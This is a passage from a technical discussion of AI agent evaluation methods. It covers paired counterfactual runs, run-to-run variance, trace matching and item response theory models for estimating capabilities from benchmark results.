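The paired runs also test the scorer. The benchmark keeps its original answer key, so an agent that correctly follows reversed evidence gets no credit. ComtradeBench's scorer credited invented records because it never compared them with the true ones, but here even an exact comparison with the key gives the wrong score.

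Zhang and Li paired runs that followed the reversed evidence with runs that didn't, and measured how often the scorer gave the higher score to the run that followed it, counting ties as half. A good scorer would get close to 1, and random choice would give 0.5. The benchmark's scorer got 0.11. Two language models given a shortened trace and the official answer did about as badly, with 0.12 for Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

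When the researchers told these judges that the agent's own analysis had to support its conclusion, and that matching the official answer wasn't enough, the figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73. This doesn't contradict the proof about single runs, because the judges were reading runs on reversed data, where the analysis can visibly disagree with the answer. Runs on the original data contain no such disagreement.

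Another fix is to offer the option "the data are insufficient". The Claude models never chose it when the data were intact, but they chose it in 57% of runs after the data were withdrawn, and credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helps much less when the evidence is reversed, because reversed evidence still supports an answer.

A strict scorer can also hide a correct response to a change in the data. The researchers tested four problems from GeneBench-Pro, which uses synthetic genetic data and requires numerical answers within a set tolerance. In one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, which made the true value −2.40, it answered −1.87. Its answer changed exactly as it should have, but both estimates were outside the tolerance, so it scored zero each time. Applying the expected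 change to the agent's earlier answer and comparing the result with its new answer shows that it responded correctly. On this measure, the Claude models' answers were consistent in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%).

### Measuring run-to-run variation first

In the invented example, one answer changed between the original and preserved versions, but one also changed between two runs of the original. Without the second run of the original, the evaluator could mistake chance for an effect of the edit.

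Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next words) ten times each on all 500 tasks. Depending on the combination, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

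Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always choose the most likely word, did not remove the variation. The scores still had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points, partly because rounding errors depend on how the server processes requests. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to a different approach to the task.

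Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether renaming the tools lowers an agent's score on these 500 tasks. The score has a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points between runs, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true fall δ of 2 points at the 5% significance level. The number of runs of each version is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8

so the evaluator needs nine runs of each version, or 9,000 attempts at individual tasks. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36 runs of each version, or 36,000 attempts.

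This calculation covers only chance variation on the same 500 tasks. If the claim extends to other tasks, the evaluator also needs more tasks, because renaming may matter more on some than on others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates these sources of variance in its formula for the number of questions needed. Related tasks, such as several questions about one document, provide less information than the same number of independent tasks.

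The number of runs needed depends on the comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated from repeated runs on a single coding task that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model, while telling apart different agents built on the same model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) considers methods that automatically improve an agent's harness. The median difference in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points, and detecting a difference of that size takes 5 independent runs per method on SpreadsheetBench but 23 on Terminal-Bench v2.1.

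Running each task only a few times is a particular problem when several edited versions are compared with the same original run. *AgentPerturb* compares the result after each edit with the result on the original task, and the agent succeeded on 16 of the 25 original tasks. If one of those successes was lucky, every edit to that task would tend to look harmful.

### Editing an agent's stored experience

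Paired versions can also show how an agent uses its memory. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, edit the log of an agent's earlier attempts and observe its next decision. Suppose the log lists action A with a score of 0.9, then action B with a score of 0.1, and the agent chooses A. It might be following the scores, preferring the name "A", or taking the first record. Three edits distinguish these rules:

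| Edit to the log | Follows scores | Prefers the name "A" | Takes the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| Swap the scores | B | A | A |
| Swap the order of the complete records | A | A | B |
| Swap the names in the log and the menu, then translate the choice back | A | B | A |

Xu and colleagues ran each version twice to subtract chance variation. Their measure is the share of decisions that differ between two versions, minus the average share that differ between repeats of the same version. If 25% of decisions differ between versions and 10% differ between repeats, the corrected effect is 15 percentage points. An edit with no effect gives zero on average.

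For GPT-6 Astra, reassigning the scores had a corrected effect of 81 points. Moving complete records had no effect, and neither did renaming the actions in both the log and the menu. Renaming the actions only in the log, which attaches each action's record to a different action, changed every decision. Because the logs were designed so that different rules would give different choices, these rates may not apply to ordinary logs.

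The same edits can separate agents that look identical in ordinary tests. The researchers trained pairs of simple memory systems to make the same decisions on the original logs. One kind added up the scores for each action, and the other read the records in sequence. Moving complete records never changed the first kind's decisions, but it changed 54% to 80% of the second kind's, even though the training target didn't depend on order.

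In a debugging test, Astra chose among 12 patches after reading the results of four earlier attempts. Swapping those results changed its first choice in 60% of runs and lowered its average score on hidden tests from 1.000 to 0.875. The score fell because Astra followed results that the researchers had made false, so the drop isn't a sign that it used its memory badly. The swap would not have lowered the score of an agent that ignored the results.

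### Changes in wording, changes in cost

Zhang and Guo found a gap of about 20 points between the effects of rewording and of changes in presentation. The gap was in the same direction in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. They compared each new answer with one original answer, so the individual rates include run-to-run variation. But much of that variation should cancel when the rates for the two kinds of edit are compared, because both use the same original answers.

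The size of the difference is less certain. It was 11.1 points for models outside the Qwen family. For a larger Qwen model held out of the main study, it was only 1.1 points across the four combinations where the researchers expected a clear gap. When a model from another family rechecked 1,486 of the judging decisions, the two judges agreed only moderately, and the difference was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations. All five types of edit were meant to preserve the correct answer, so the study tests invariance but can't show whether agents respond to a change in meaning.

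Zhang and Guo also compared the traces. After a paraphrase or synonym change, the agent usually began with the same action, but its later reasoning differed more from the original, and the divergence lasted 0.17 steps longer. In their basic count, two steps match only if their text is identical apart from spacing, so an agent that repeats the new wording of a question seems to diverge even if its reasoning is the same.

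An agent can also keep the same success rate but work differently. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) rewrote software projects without changing what the code does. Most success rates changed modestly, but on SWE-bench Verified the agents' costs rose in all eight combinations of model and harness, by 4.0% to 22.9%. With one harness, Opus took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten code but cost 4.0% more. The extra cost counts against invariance if the claim about the agent's capability includes a budget.

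### Deciding which steps correspond

To compare traces from two versions of a task, the evaluator has to decide which steps correspond. This usually means translating the edited version's trace into the terms of the original (the map), then pairing up individual steps (the matching). Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026) argue in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* that the choice of map and matching is part of the measurement and can produce a false result on its own.

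An agent can look sensitive to a change in tool names when it isn't, if the evaluator compares traces without mapping the new names to the old ones. *AgentLTL* (2026) measures the distance between two traces by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. A different tool name adds 1 to the distance, and the same tool with different arguments adds 0.5. Suppose an evaluator renames `read_file` to `open_document`, and the agent makes the same three calls under the new name. The distance is 3, and AgentLTL's score, exp(−distance), falls from 1 to 0.05. If the evaluator translates the new name back to the old one before comparing the traces, the distance is 0.

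Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar found this error in traces from an agent working on pylint, a program that checks Python code. They rewrote the code in a way meant to preserve its behaviour, and the raw traces differed by 0.175 on their scale. But the edit produced a difference of 0.176 even with no agent involved. After they mapped the traces onto the original code, the difference was 0.019, below the limit of 0.05 they had set in advance.

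A map that removes too much makes an agent look invariant when it isn't. The extreme case turns every trace into the same trace, which hides every difference between them. More realistic maps can also hide failures. In one test, the researchers used wrappers, which are code around a function that may check its inputs or handle its errors. A map that deleted the wrappers worked perfectly on harmless examples but erased all 16 prepared failures, because the faults were in the wrappers. A map that instead moved the wrapper code back to its original place preserved all 16.

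Some published scores also leave out too much. Earth-Agent, a benchmark of tool use, measures how much of the expected sequence of tools appears at the start of the agent's trace. Extra steps after that sequence don't lower the score, although the benchmark's paper interprets the score as penalising them. The score was perfect for 218 of 1,532 traces (14%) that didn't match the expected sequence exactly. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence instead put a different model first. The original score may still be appropriate if extra steps don't matter for the claim.

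### Testing a map from both sides

The evaluator therefore has to test a map on two kinds of examples:

- Pairs of traces that differ only because of the edit. After mapping, the distance between them should be below a limit fixed in advance.
- Pairs of traces that differ in behaviour, such as a correct repair and a faulty one. After mapping, the distance should still be at least a set fraction of the original distance, and the map should preserve any result that matters, such as which test fails.

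Testing a map only on harmless examples isn't enough. For any map that works on all of them, one can make another that treats them identically but hides a failure by turning some untested harmful trace into a harmless one. Adding harmful examples reduces this risk, but the test still covers only the kinds of failure in those examples.

Sometimes no suitable map exists. Suppose each trace is a list of numbers, and an edit or a change in behaviour shifts that list in certain directions. A linear map can remove every shift the edit can cause without removing any behavioural shift if and only if the two kinds of shift share no direction. For example, if the evaluator records only the number of tool calls, and both the edit and the harmful behaviour add one call, no map can remove one effect and keep the other. The evaluator has to record something else, such as which tools the agent called.

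When the two sets of directions are different but close, a map exists but may retain little of the behavioural change. If the evaluator projects out the edit's directions, the smallest fraction of the change that can remain is the sine of the smallest angle between the two sets. That fraction is 100% at 90 degrees, 50% at 30 degrees and about 10% at 6 degrees, where run-to-run variation could easily hide what remains.

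The evidence for two-sided testing comes mainly from examples the researchers constructed. Their preregistered test on 24 sets of real agent runs did not show that the map preserved real differences in behaviour. The mapped traces looked invariant, but the agent may have behaved the same way each time, or the map may have erased a difference.

### When several matchings are equally good

Even with a good map, there can be more than one best way to match the traces. Suppose an agent runs the same command five times on the original task and four times on the edited one. The smallest change between the traces is one deletion, but the deleted command could be the first or the last. Two programs could both find a best matching, yet one could report that the agent diverged at the start and the other that it diverged at the end.

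Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar checked how often this happens in 1,699 published pairs of traces from coding and database tasks. An earlier study had used the position of the differences to judge whether agents diverged early or late. Of the 1,586 pairs with differences, 55.9% got different labels under two fixed rules for breaking ties. For one group of runs by the coding agent Codex, the average position of the differences could be anywhere from 22% to 80% of the way through the trace.

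The problem was much worse for Codex than for OpenHands, another coding agent, because Codex's traces mostly repeat the same tool name. The possible positions spanned an average of 47% of the trace for Codex and 9% for OpenHands. Recording the full command instead of only the tool name should break many of these ties, but not when the agent repeats exactly the same command. In another benchmark, M3-Bench, the researchers compared a trace containing repeated identical calls with itself. They found 32 equally good matchings, and the score for whether the steps were in the right order ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which matching was used.

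Ties can also affect training when developers reward individual steps for matching a reference trace. MatchTIR is one such method. With the training set-up described in its paper, choosing a different matching among those tied for best turned some rewards into penalties, or the reverse, in 14 of the 20 groups of runs where the choice made a material difference. With the public code's default settings, this happened in 6 of 20 groups, and in none of the 7 that remained after the researchers excluded duplicate calls and tool errors. They did not measure whether these changes made the trained agents worse.

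An evaluator can choose a tie-breaking rule in advance, which makes the result reproducible, but the result still depends on the rule. If the claim is about the agent, it is safer to calculate the result for every best matching and report the range. The evaluator can then justifiably say that the agent diverged early only if the divergence is early in every best matching.

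## Estimating capabilities from the results and fixing what the data leave open

An item response model can estimate capabilities from a matrix of many agents' scores on many tasks. But more than one set of estimates always fits the matrix equally well, however many agents and tasks it covers, so the evaluator has to add constraints to choose among them. Some constraints are only conventions, like measuring height from sea level, but others are claims about the agents or tasks and can be false.

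### The zero of the scale

The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the difference between an agent's capability θ and a task's difficulty b, so adding 2 to every θ and every b changes no prediction. For example, an agent with θ = 1 has a 0.73 probability of success on a task with b = 0, and the probability is still 0.73 when θ = 3 and b = 2. No response matrix can therefore show which set of values is correct.

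The usual constraint sets the average capability of the agents to 0. This makes each estimate relative to the group, without assuming anything about any particular agent. If the evaluator adds ten stronger agents and sets the average to 0 again, the estimates for all the earlier agents fall, though those agents haven't changed. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, consider this a problem for AI evaluation in particular, because the population of systems changes constantly. An evaluator can instead fix the difficulties of a few tasks and reuse those values in later rounds. This works only if the difficulties stay the same, and tasks become easier if their solutions enter the training data.

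Gaps in the matrix can make the problem worse. Suppose the older agents attempted only old tasks and the newer agents only new ones. The evaluator can then add 2 to the capabilities and difficulties in the newer block alone without changing any prediction, so the evaluator can't tell from the results whether the newer agents are better. Setting the average capability to 0 within each block means assuming that the two generations are equally capable on average. Running a few agents on both sets of tasks links the blocks and removes this ambiguity.

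### The unit and the direction

The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a discrimination, a. If an agent has θ = 2 and a task has b = 1 and a = 1, the product is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, which gives a success probability of 0.73. Halving a and doubling both θ and b gives 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, so the probability is the same.

Evaluators usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of the agents' capabilities to 1. The Rasch model fixes it by giving every task a discrimination of 1, which also assumes that all tasks separate strong agents from weak ones equally well.

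These choices limit how the estimates can be interpreted. If agent A has θ = 2 and agent B has θ = 1, A is not "twice as capable", since moving the zero can change these values to 4 and 3. If A leads B by twice as much as B leads C, that remains true after any change of zero or unit. But this comparison of gaps still depends on the logistic curve. An evaluator could replace θ and b in the Rasch model with φ = exp(θ) and δ = exp(b) and write the probability of success as φ / (φ + δ). The predictions stay the same, but equal gaps between agents become equal ratios. Only the order of the agents stays the same under every such relabelling.

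The results don't even fix the direction of the scale. Reversing the sign of every a, θ and b leaves a(θ − b) unchanged but reverses the agents' ranking. The usual fix is to require that no discrimination is negative, which assumes that a more capable agent is never less likely to pass. A task with a wrong answer key can violate this assumption, because agents that solve it correctly are marked as failing. Under the constraint, the task's estimated discrimination will tend to be 0, so it will look uninformative instead of faulty.

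*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem on what remains after this constraint. Its model is aθ + d, where the intercept d measures how easy the task is for an agent with θ = 0. According to the theorem, the success probabilities determine the order of the capabilities, the discriminations and the intercepts if the agents are not all equally capable and at least one task discriminates.

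The part about the intercepts also needs a fixed zero for the capability scale, which the theorem's conditions don't include. Suppose two tasks have discriminations 1 and 2 and intercepts 0 and 0.5. Adding 1 to every capability and subtracting each task's discrimination from its intercept changes no prediction, but the intercepts become −1 and −1.5, so the second task now looks harder than the first instead of easier. The difficulties b = −d/a keep their order, so they are safer to compare.

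### The direction of several axes

With two capabilities, a common model is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Suppose an agent has capabilities (2, 0) and a task has discriminations (1, 0) and b = 0. The sum is 2, so the agent passes with probability 0.88. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes the agent's capabilities to (1.41, 1.41) and the task's discriminations to (0.71, 0.71), but the sum is still 2. The agent had only the first capability before the rotation and the task needed only that one, whereas now the agent has both in equal measure and the task needs both. If the evaluator rotates every agent and task in the same way, no prediction changes.

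Evaluators usually fix the axes by assuming that certain tasks don't need certain capabilities. With two capabilities, one task that needs only the first and another that needs only the second are enough, provided the evaluator is right about those tasks. If a supposedly pure arithmetic task also requires careful reading, the "arithmetic" axis will partly measure reading for every agent. Some software instead rotates the axes until each task depends mainly on one capability. The rotation rule produces that pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence that the capabilities really divide that way.

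*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each benchmark domain its own capability and lets the domain's questions depend only on that capability, which fixes the axes. Its estimation method penalises differences between domains, on the assumption that they are small. This can make the estimates more precise when the assumption holds, but it could hide an agent's unusual weakness in one domain.

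*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the same analysis to safety benchmarks. It identifies three latent abilities from the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks. According to its summary, 1% to 3% of the questions are enough to predict how a model performs on the full set. This helps cut testing costs, but accurate predictions can't show that these three abilities are the right way to divide up safety, because rotating the axes leaves every prediction unchanged.

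### Guessing and perfect scores

On a multiple-choice question, an agent without the relevant capability still has some chance of success. The three-parameter model includes this chance as c:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In principle the results can determine c, but almost all the information about it comes from weak agents. The table compares a task that allows guessing with one that doesn't.

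| Capability θ | c = 0.25, a = 1.5, b = 0 | c = 0, a = 1.42, b = −0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| −2 | 28.6% | 8.4% |

If all the agents have θ = 0, it takes about 10,000 results to have an 80% chance of telling these two curves apart at the 5% level. If they have θ = −2, about 20 results are enough. An evaluator who tests only strong models will therefore learn almost nothing about the parameter in practice, even though it is identifiable in theory.

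A common remedy is to fix c at one divided by the number of options, or 0.25 for a question with four. This assumes that an agent that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to choose each option. An agent that always picks the first option, or favors a plausible wrong answer, violates the assumption. For open-ended tasks such as writing a patch, c = 0 is usually reasonable.

An agent that passes every task has no finite best estimate of its capability, because a higher capability always makes that result more probable. Under the Rasch model, the probability of passing 50 tasks of difficulty 0 is 40% for a capability of θ = 4, 88% for θ = 6 and almost 100% for θ = 10. Evaluators usually solve this with a prior, an assumed distribution of capabilities before seeing the results. With a normal prior centred on 0, the same 50 passes give a most probable capability of 2.8 if the prior's standard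 deviation is 1 and 3.9 if it is 2, a difference that comes entirely from the prior.

A gap between two models near a benchmark's ceiling could be large in units of θ and still be uncertain. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, but their estimated positions on the latent scale ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this spread as extra resolution among the safest models. Some of it may be, because a pass on a highly discriminating question counts for more. But the differences depend on the few questions that these models still fail.

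### One agent's results

The estimates so far depend on having many agents. A single agent provides only one row of passes and fails, and a pass could mean that the agent is capable or that the task is easy. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that estimating an agent's ability is straightforward when the task parameters are known, and harder when both are unknown. The evaluator can take the difficulties from earlier tests of other agents, but as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out, those difficulties depend on which agents were tested and give no information about new tasks.

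That paper's own method, ADeLe, rates the demands of each task directly. For each capability, experts write a rubric that describes what a task at each level requires, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate thousands of tasks. Adding a new task requires only rating it. The method assumes that the ratings are accurate and that tasks the rater judges demanding are also demanding for the agent.

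*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) builds on ADeLe to profile individual agents. Two language models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on 18 capabilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings didn't agree. They combined the other 16 into eight because demanding questions tend to need many capabilities at once, so the results would have given little basis for telling the 16 apart.

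Even when tasks have difficulty ratings, one agent's results don't fully determine its capability. Suppose an agent passes 88% of tasks at level 1, 50% at level 3 and 12% at level 5. The log-odds of success are 2, 0 and −2, so they fall by 1 per level. This fits a capability of 3 if each level adds 1 to the difficulty, since 3 − D gives the right log-odds at every level D. It fits a capability of 6 equally well if each level adds 2 to the difficulty and the discrimination is 0.5, since 0.5 × (6 − 2D) is also 3 − D. The results show that the agent has an even chance at level 3, but not how far apart the levels are on the capability scale.

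Prunty and colleagues therefore fix this steepness at 1. They also give every capability the same weight, because they can't tell from one agent's results whether a capability matters more to success or the agent has more of it. They suggest that fitting many agents together could relax both assumptions, because the agents would share the same weights and steepness. This would also let the evaluator estimate a separate difficulty for each task instead of relying on the rating alone, though someone would still have to choose the unit.

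### A baseline shared by all agents

The results alone also can't determine the level of an agent's profile, meaning its average capability. The model adds a baseline to the log-odds of every task, so raising all of an agent's capabilities by 2 and lowering its baseline by 2 changes no prediction. This shift also leaves the profile's shape, meaning the agent's relative strengths and weaknesses, unchanged. To see how much this ambiguity matters, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities from the simulated results.

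| | Separate baseline for each agent | One shared baseline | True baseline known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true shape | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation with true level | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Pairs ranked correctly on suitability for work | 53% | 90% | 89% |

With a separate baseline for each agent, the method recovered each agent's relative strengths but gave almost no information about which agents were more capable overall. Its rankings of their suitability for work were close to chance. Using the same baseline for all agents solved both problems.

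The simulation can't show that real agents share a baseline, because all the simulated agents were given the same one. If a real agent often fails for a reason unrelated to the eight capabilities, such as putting its answer in the wrong format, those failures lower its estimated capabilities because the shared baseline can't account for them.

How the capabilities combine is similarly uncertain. On some tasks, one capability can make up for another. *General Scales* gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. On other tasks, the weakest capability decides the result. Prunty and colleagues tried five settings between these extremes and chose the one that best recovered the worst-recovered capability, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.61 for full compensation. They say they selected these settings to make the profiles identifiable and have not tested whether real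 tasks work that way. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against choosing assumptions in order to make a model identifiable.

The researchers then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average capability, 3.70, and the four weakest models averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. Across the six models, average capability was highest for semantic memory, at 5.59, and lowest for object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist), at 0.29. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the models are strong in knowledge and language and weak in planning and reasoning about objects.

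Comparisons between models on one capability are easier to defend than this comparison between capabilities. Each capability has its own rubric for defining levels, and the researchers don't assume that level 4 means the same in each. If the object-permanence rubric had numbered every active level two higher, all the models' estimates for that capability would have risen by about 2 with no change in the results. The estimate for semantic memory is also above the level of any question in the battery, since none reached level 5 on any capability.

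### A missing task feature

Burden and colleagues developed the statistical method behind these profiles, which they called a measurement layout. It is a network of equations linking an agent's capabilities and a task's features to the chance of success. If an agent fails a task that requires memory, navigation and object permanence, but passes tasks that require only memory or only navigation, it is probably weak at object permanence. The method combines many such comparisons to estimate a probability distribution for each capability of a single agent.

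Burden and colleagues tested it on a battery of 2,188 tasks in a simulated 3D world, where an agent has to reach a reward that may be hidden. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results. A second team designed the layout and inferred the profiles without knowing how the agents worked. The second team's descriptions were correct for about 75% of the agents.

Agent 23 was built to have reliable object permanence in tasks with cups but to pass only 10% of tasks of other types. The layout did not include the type of task, so it attributed the failures to a lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms. This mistake was reasonable given the battery, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. Adding cup tasks with platforms, or other object-permanence tasks without them, would help to separate these explanations from the effect of task type,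 provided that the layout also recorded the type.

The typical error in the estimate of object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose designers used only features in the layout, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents. An evaluator doesn't know which group a real agent belongs to.

The layout also failed to detect two agents that the designers called fraudsters. Both agents went to where they had last seen the reward, without understanding that it still existed. They passed 99% and 94% of the tasks and looked like agents with excellent object permanence. Their rule led them into lava only in tasks where the reward moves while the lights are out, a design based on an experiment with chicks. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks tested object permanence this way. An audit before the runs could have listed this rule and shown how few tasks would expose it.

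### How many capabilities there are

The evaluator also has to decide how many capabilities to include, and the results may not determine the number. Suppose a battery has several coding tasks and several mathematics tasks, and an agent's result on each task is a continuous score. A loading is the correlation between a task's score and a capability. Here are two explanations:

- There are two capabilities, coding and mathematics, with a correlation of 0.5. Each task has a loading of 0.8 on its own capability. Two coding tasks then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a coding task and a mathematics task have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.
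- There are three uncorrelated capabilities: a general one, one specific to coding and one specific to mathematics. Each task has a loading of 0.566 on the general capability and 0.566 on its specific one. Two coding tasks have a correlation of 0.566² + 0.566² = 0.64, and tasks from different subjects share only the general capability, so their correlation is 0.566² = 0.32.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, these correlations contain all the information in the data about the structure, so the explanations are observationally equivalent. But they describe an agent differently. Under one, the agent is good at coding, while under the other it might be good in general with no special strength in coding. Psychometricians call the model with a general capability and specific ones a bifactor model.

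Including more subjects can make it possible to test whether a single general capability explains the correlations between subject capabilities. With six subjects, the model has to reproduce 15 pairwise correlations using only six loadings, one per subject, so it can fail to fit the data. With three subjects, it has three loadings for three correlations, so it can be rejected only if the solution is impossible, for example because a loading is above 1.

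### Six structures for one leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six such structures using results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. They fitted each structure to many random subsets of the questions.

The table gives the median of each of three measures of fit. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations, with a penalty for complexity, and 0.06 or less is traditionally a close fit. CFI measures how much better the structure fits than assuming the questions are uncorrelated, and 0.95 or more is traditionally a good fit. AUC measures how well the structure predicts results it was not fitted to, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

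| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general capability | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| A general capability that acts through one capability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One capability per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific capabilities | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

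Five of the six structures count as a close fit by RMSEA, although they differ in how many capabilities they include. None counts as a good fit by CFI. Hardy and colleagues note that these thresholds come from much smaller studies, so they also judge each structure by how well it predicts new results. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts poorly, which they attribute to overfitting. They prefer the plain bifactor model as the best balance of fit, prediction and simplicity.

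Two further checks weaken the case for treating the benchmarks as separate capabilities. The flexible structures could still fit well when the researchers shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark. Every structure also left correlations between some questions unexplained, contrary to the assumption of local independence.

The general capability is well supported as a description of this group of models, but it may not be a single ability inside any of them. It rises steeply with model size, and the leaderboard mixes small and large models. If larger models are better at everything, results on all the benchmarks will correlate even if each benchmark depends on a different ability. Many entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide less evidence than 4,000 independently built models would.

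Hardy and colleagues also divided up the variance in benchmark scores:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor (who submitted the model) | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Type of deployment or tuning | 1.9% |
| Interactions between these | 27.3% |
| Everything else | 15.0% |

Benchmarks account for a share of the variance because some are harder than others. This affects all models alike, so it doesn't change their ranking. Contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance, more than architecture and deployment together. Hardy and colleagues warn against attributing this to the contributors themselves, since the category also captures differences in training data, tuning and documentation. Contributor variance is noise for a claim about architectures, but not for one about training methods.

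Ranking the models by the general capability instead of their average score largely preserved their order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the about 43 models in the top 1% stayed there. The researchers conclude that noise strongly affects the top of the leaderboard. Their choice of structure and their adjustments for size, tuning and contributor may also explain part of the change. A user who cares about performance on these six benchmarks has no reason to prefer the general capability to the average.

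### When the estimation itself fails

An identifiable model can still give bad estimates. School exams usually have many more candidates than questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have more tasks than agents. For SWE-bench Verified's 134 agents and 500 tasks, the two-parameter model has 1,000 task parameters and 134 capabilities to estimate, with only 134 results for each task. Each new task adds two parameters of its own, so adding tasks doesn't make the existing task parameters much more precise. Even in the best case, where the evaluator already knows the capabilities and they all match the task's difficulty, the standard error of that difficulty is about 0.17 with 134 agents and 0.45 with 20.

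Many estimation methods also assume that capabilities are normally distributed. This can cause problems because a set of AI models may contain a cluster of similar frontier models and a long tail of weaker ones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the effects of such distributions in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took realistic task parameters and capability distributions from six benchmarks, simulated results under three item response models, and compared four estimation methods.

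The classical methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The faster methods could, but their rankings and task parameters were unreliable when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed. One of the four methods was a neural network of the kind Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed for language-model benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. The researchers simulated the data and so knew the true values, which means these errors can't come from disagreement about what capability means. However, the simulated results followed an item response model, and real results may fit one less well.

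Fitting can also fail with many models. Qu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks with results from 2,211 models. The widely used program `mirt` failed to converge on four of them, which they attribute to the structure of the data. Questions that nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, are a common cause of such failures. Their algorithm finished on all six benchmarks and was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. They prove that it converges to a point where small changes no longer improve the fit, but a better solution could exist elsewhere.

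An evaluator with few agents can learn more about each one by using graded results instead of a single pass or fail. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines pass/fail results with probabilities on one capability scale, even when only some of the models have both kinds of result. Graded results reduce the effect of chance on each agent's result on a task, but they can't show how a task separates levels of capability that no tested agent has.

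Before trusting a ranking, it is also worth repeating Jiang and colleagues' exercise on a small scale. The evaluator fits the model, simulates new results from the fitted values with the same number of agents and tasks, and fits the model again to those results. If the new ranking differs much from the original, the original is at least as doubtful. Passing this test shows only that the method works if the model is right.

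### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a widely quoted attempt to put AI models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the two-parameter model but treats each benchmark as one large task and uses an AI model's average score on it instead of a pass or fail. The method estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark. The AI models don't all need to take the same benchmarks, as long as they share enough of them to link the results.

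The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. Epoch fixes both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If the fitted capabilities of these models were 1 and 2, a model with a fitted capability of 2.5 would have an index of 130 + 20 × (2.5 − 1) = 160. It would be half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the zero is arbitrary, the 7% difference between 150 and 160 would not mean that the model is 7% more capable than GPT-5.

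Even comparing gaps assumes that the curve relating capability to benchmark scores has the right shape. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but turn a steady rise in the index into an accelerating or slowing one.

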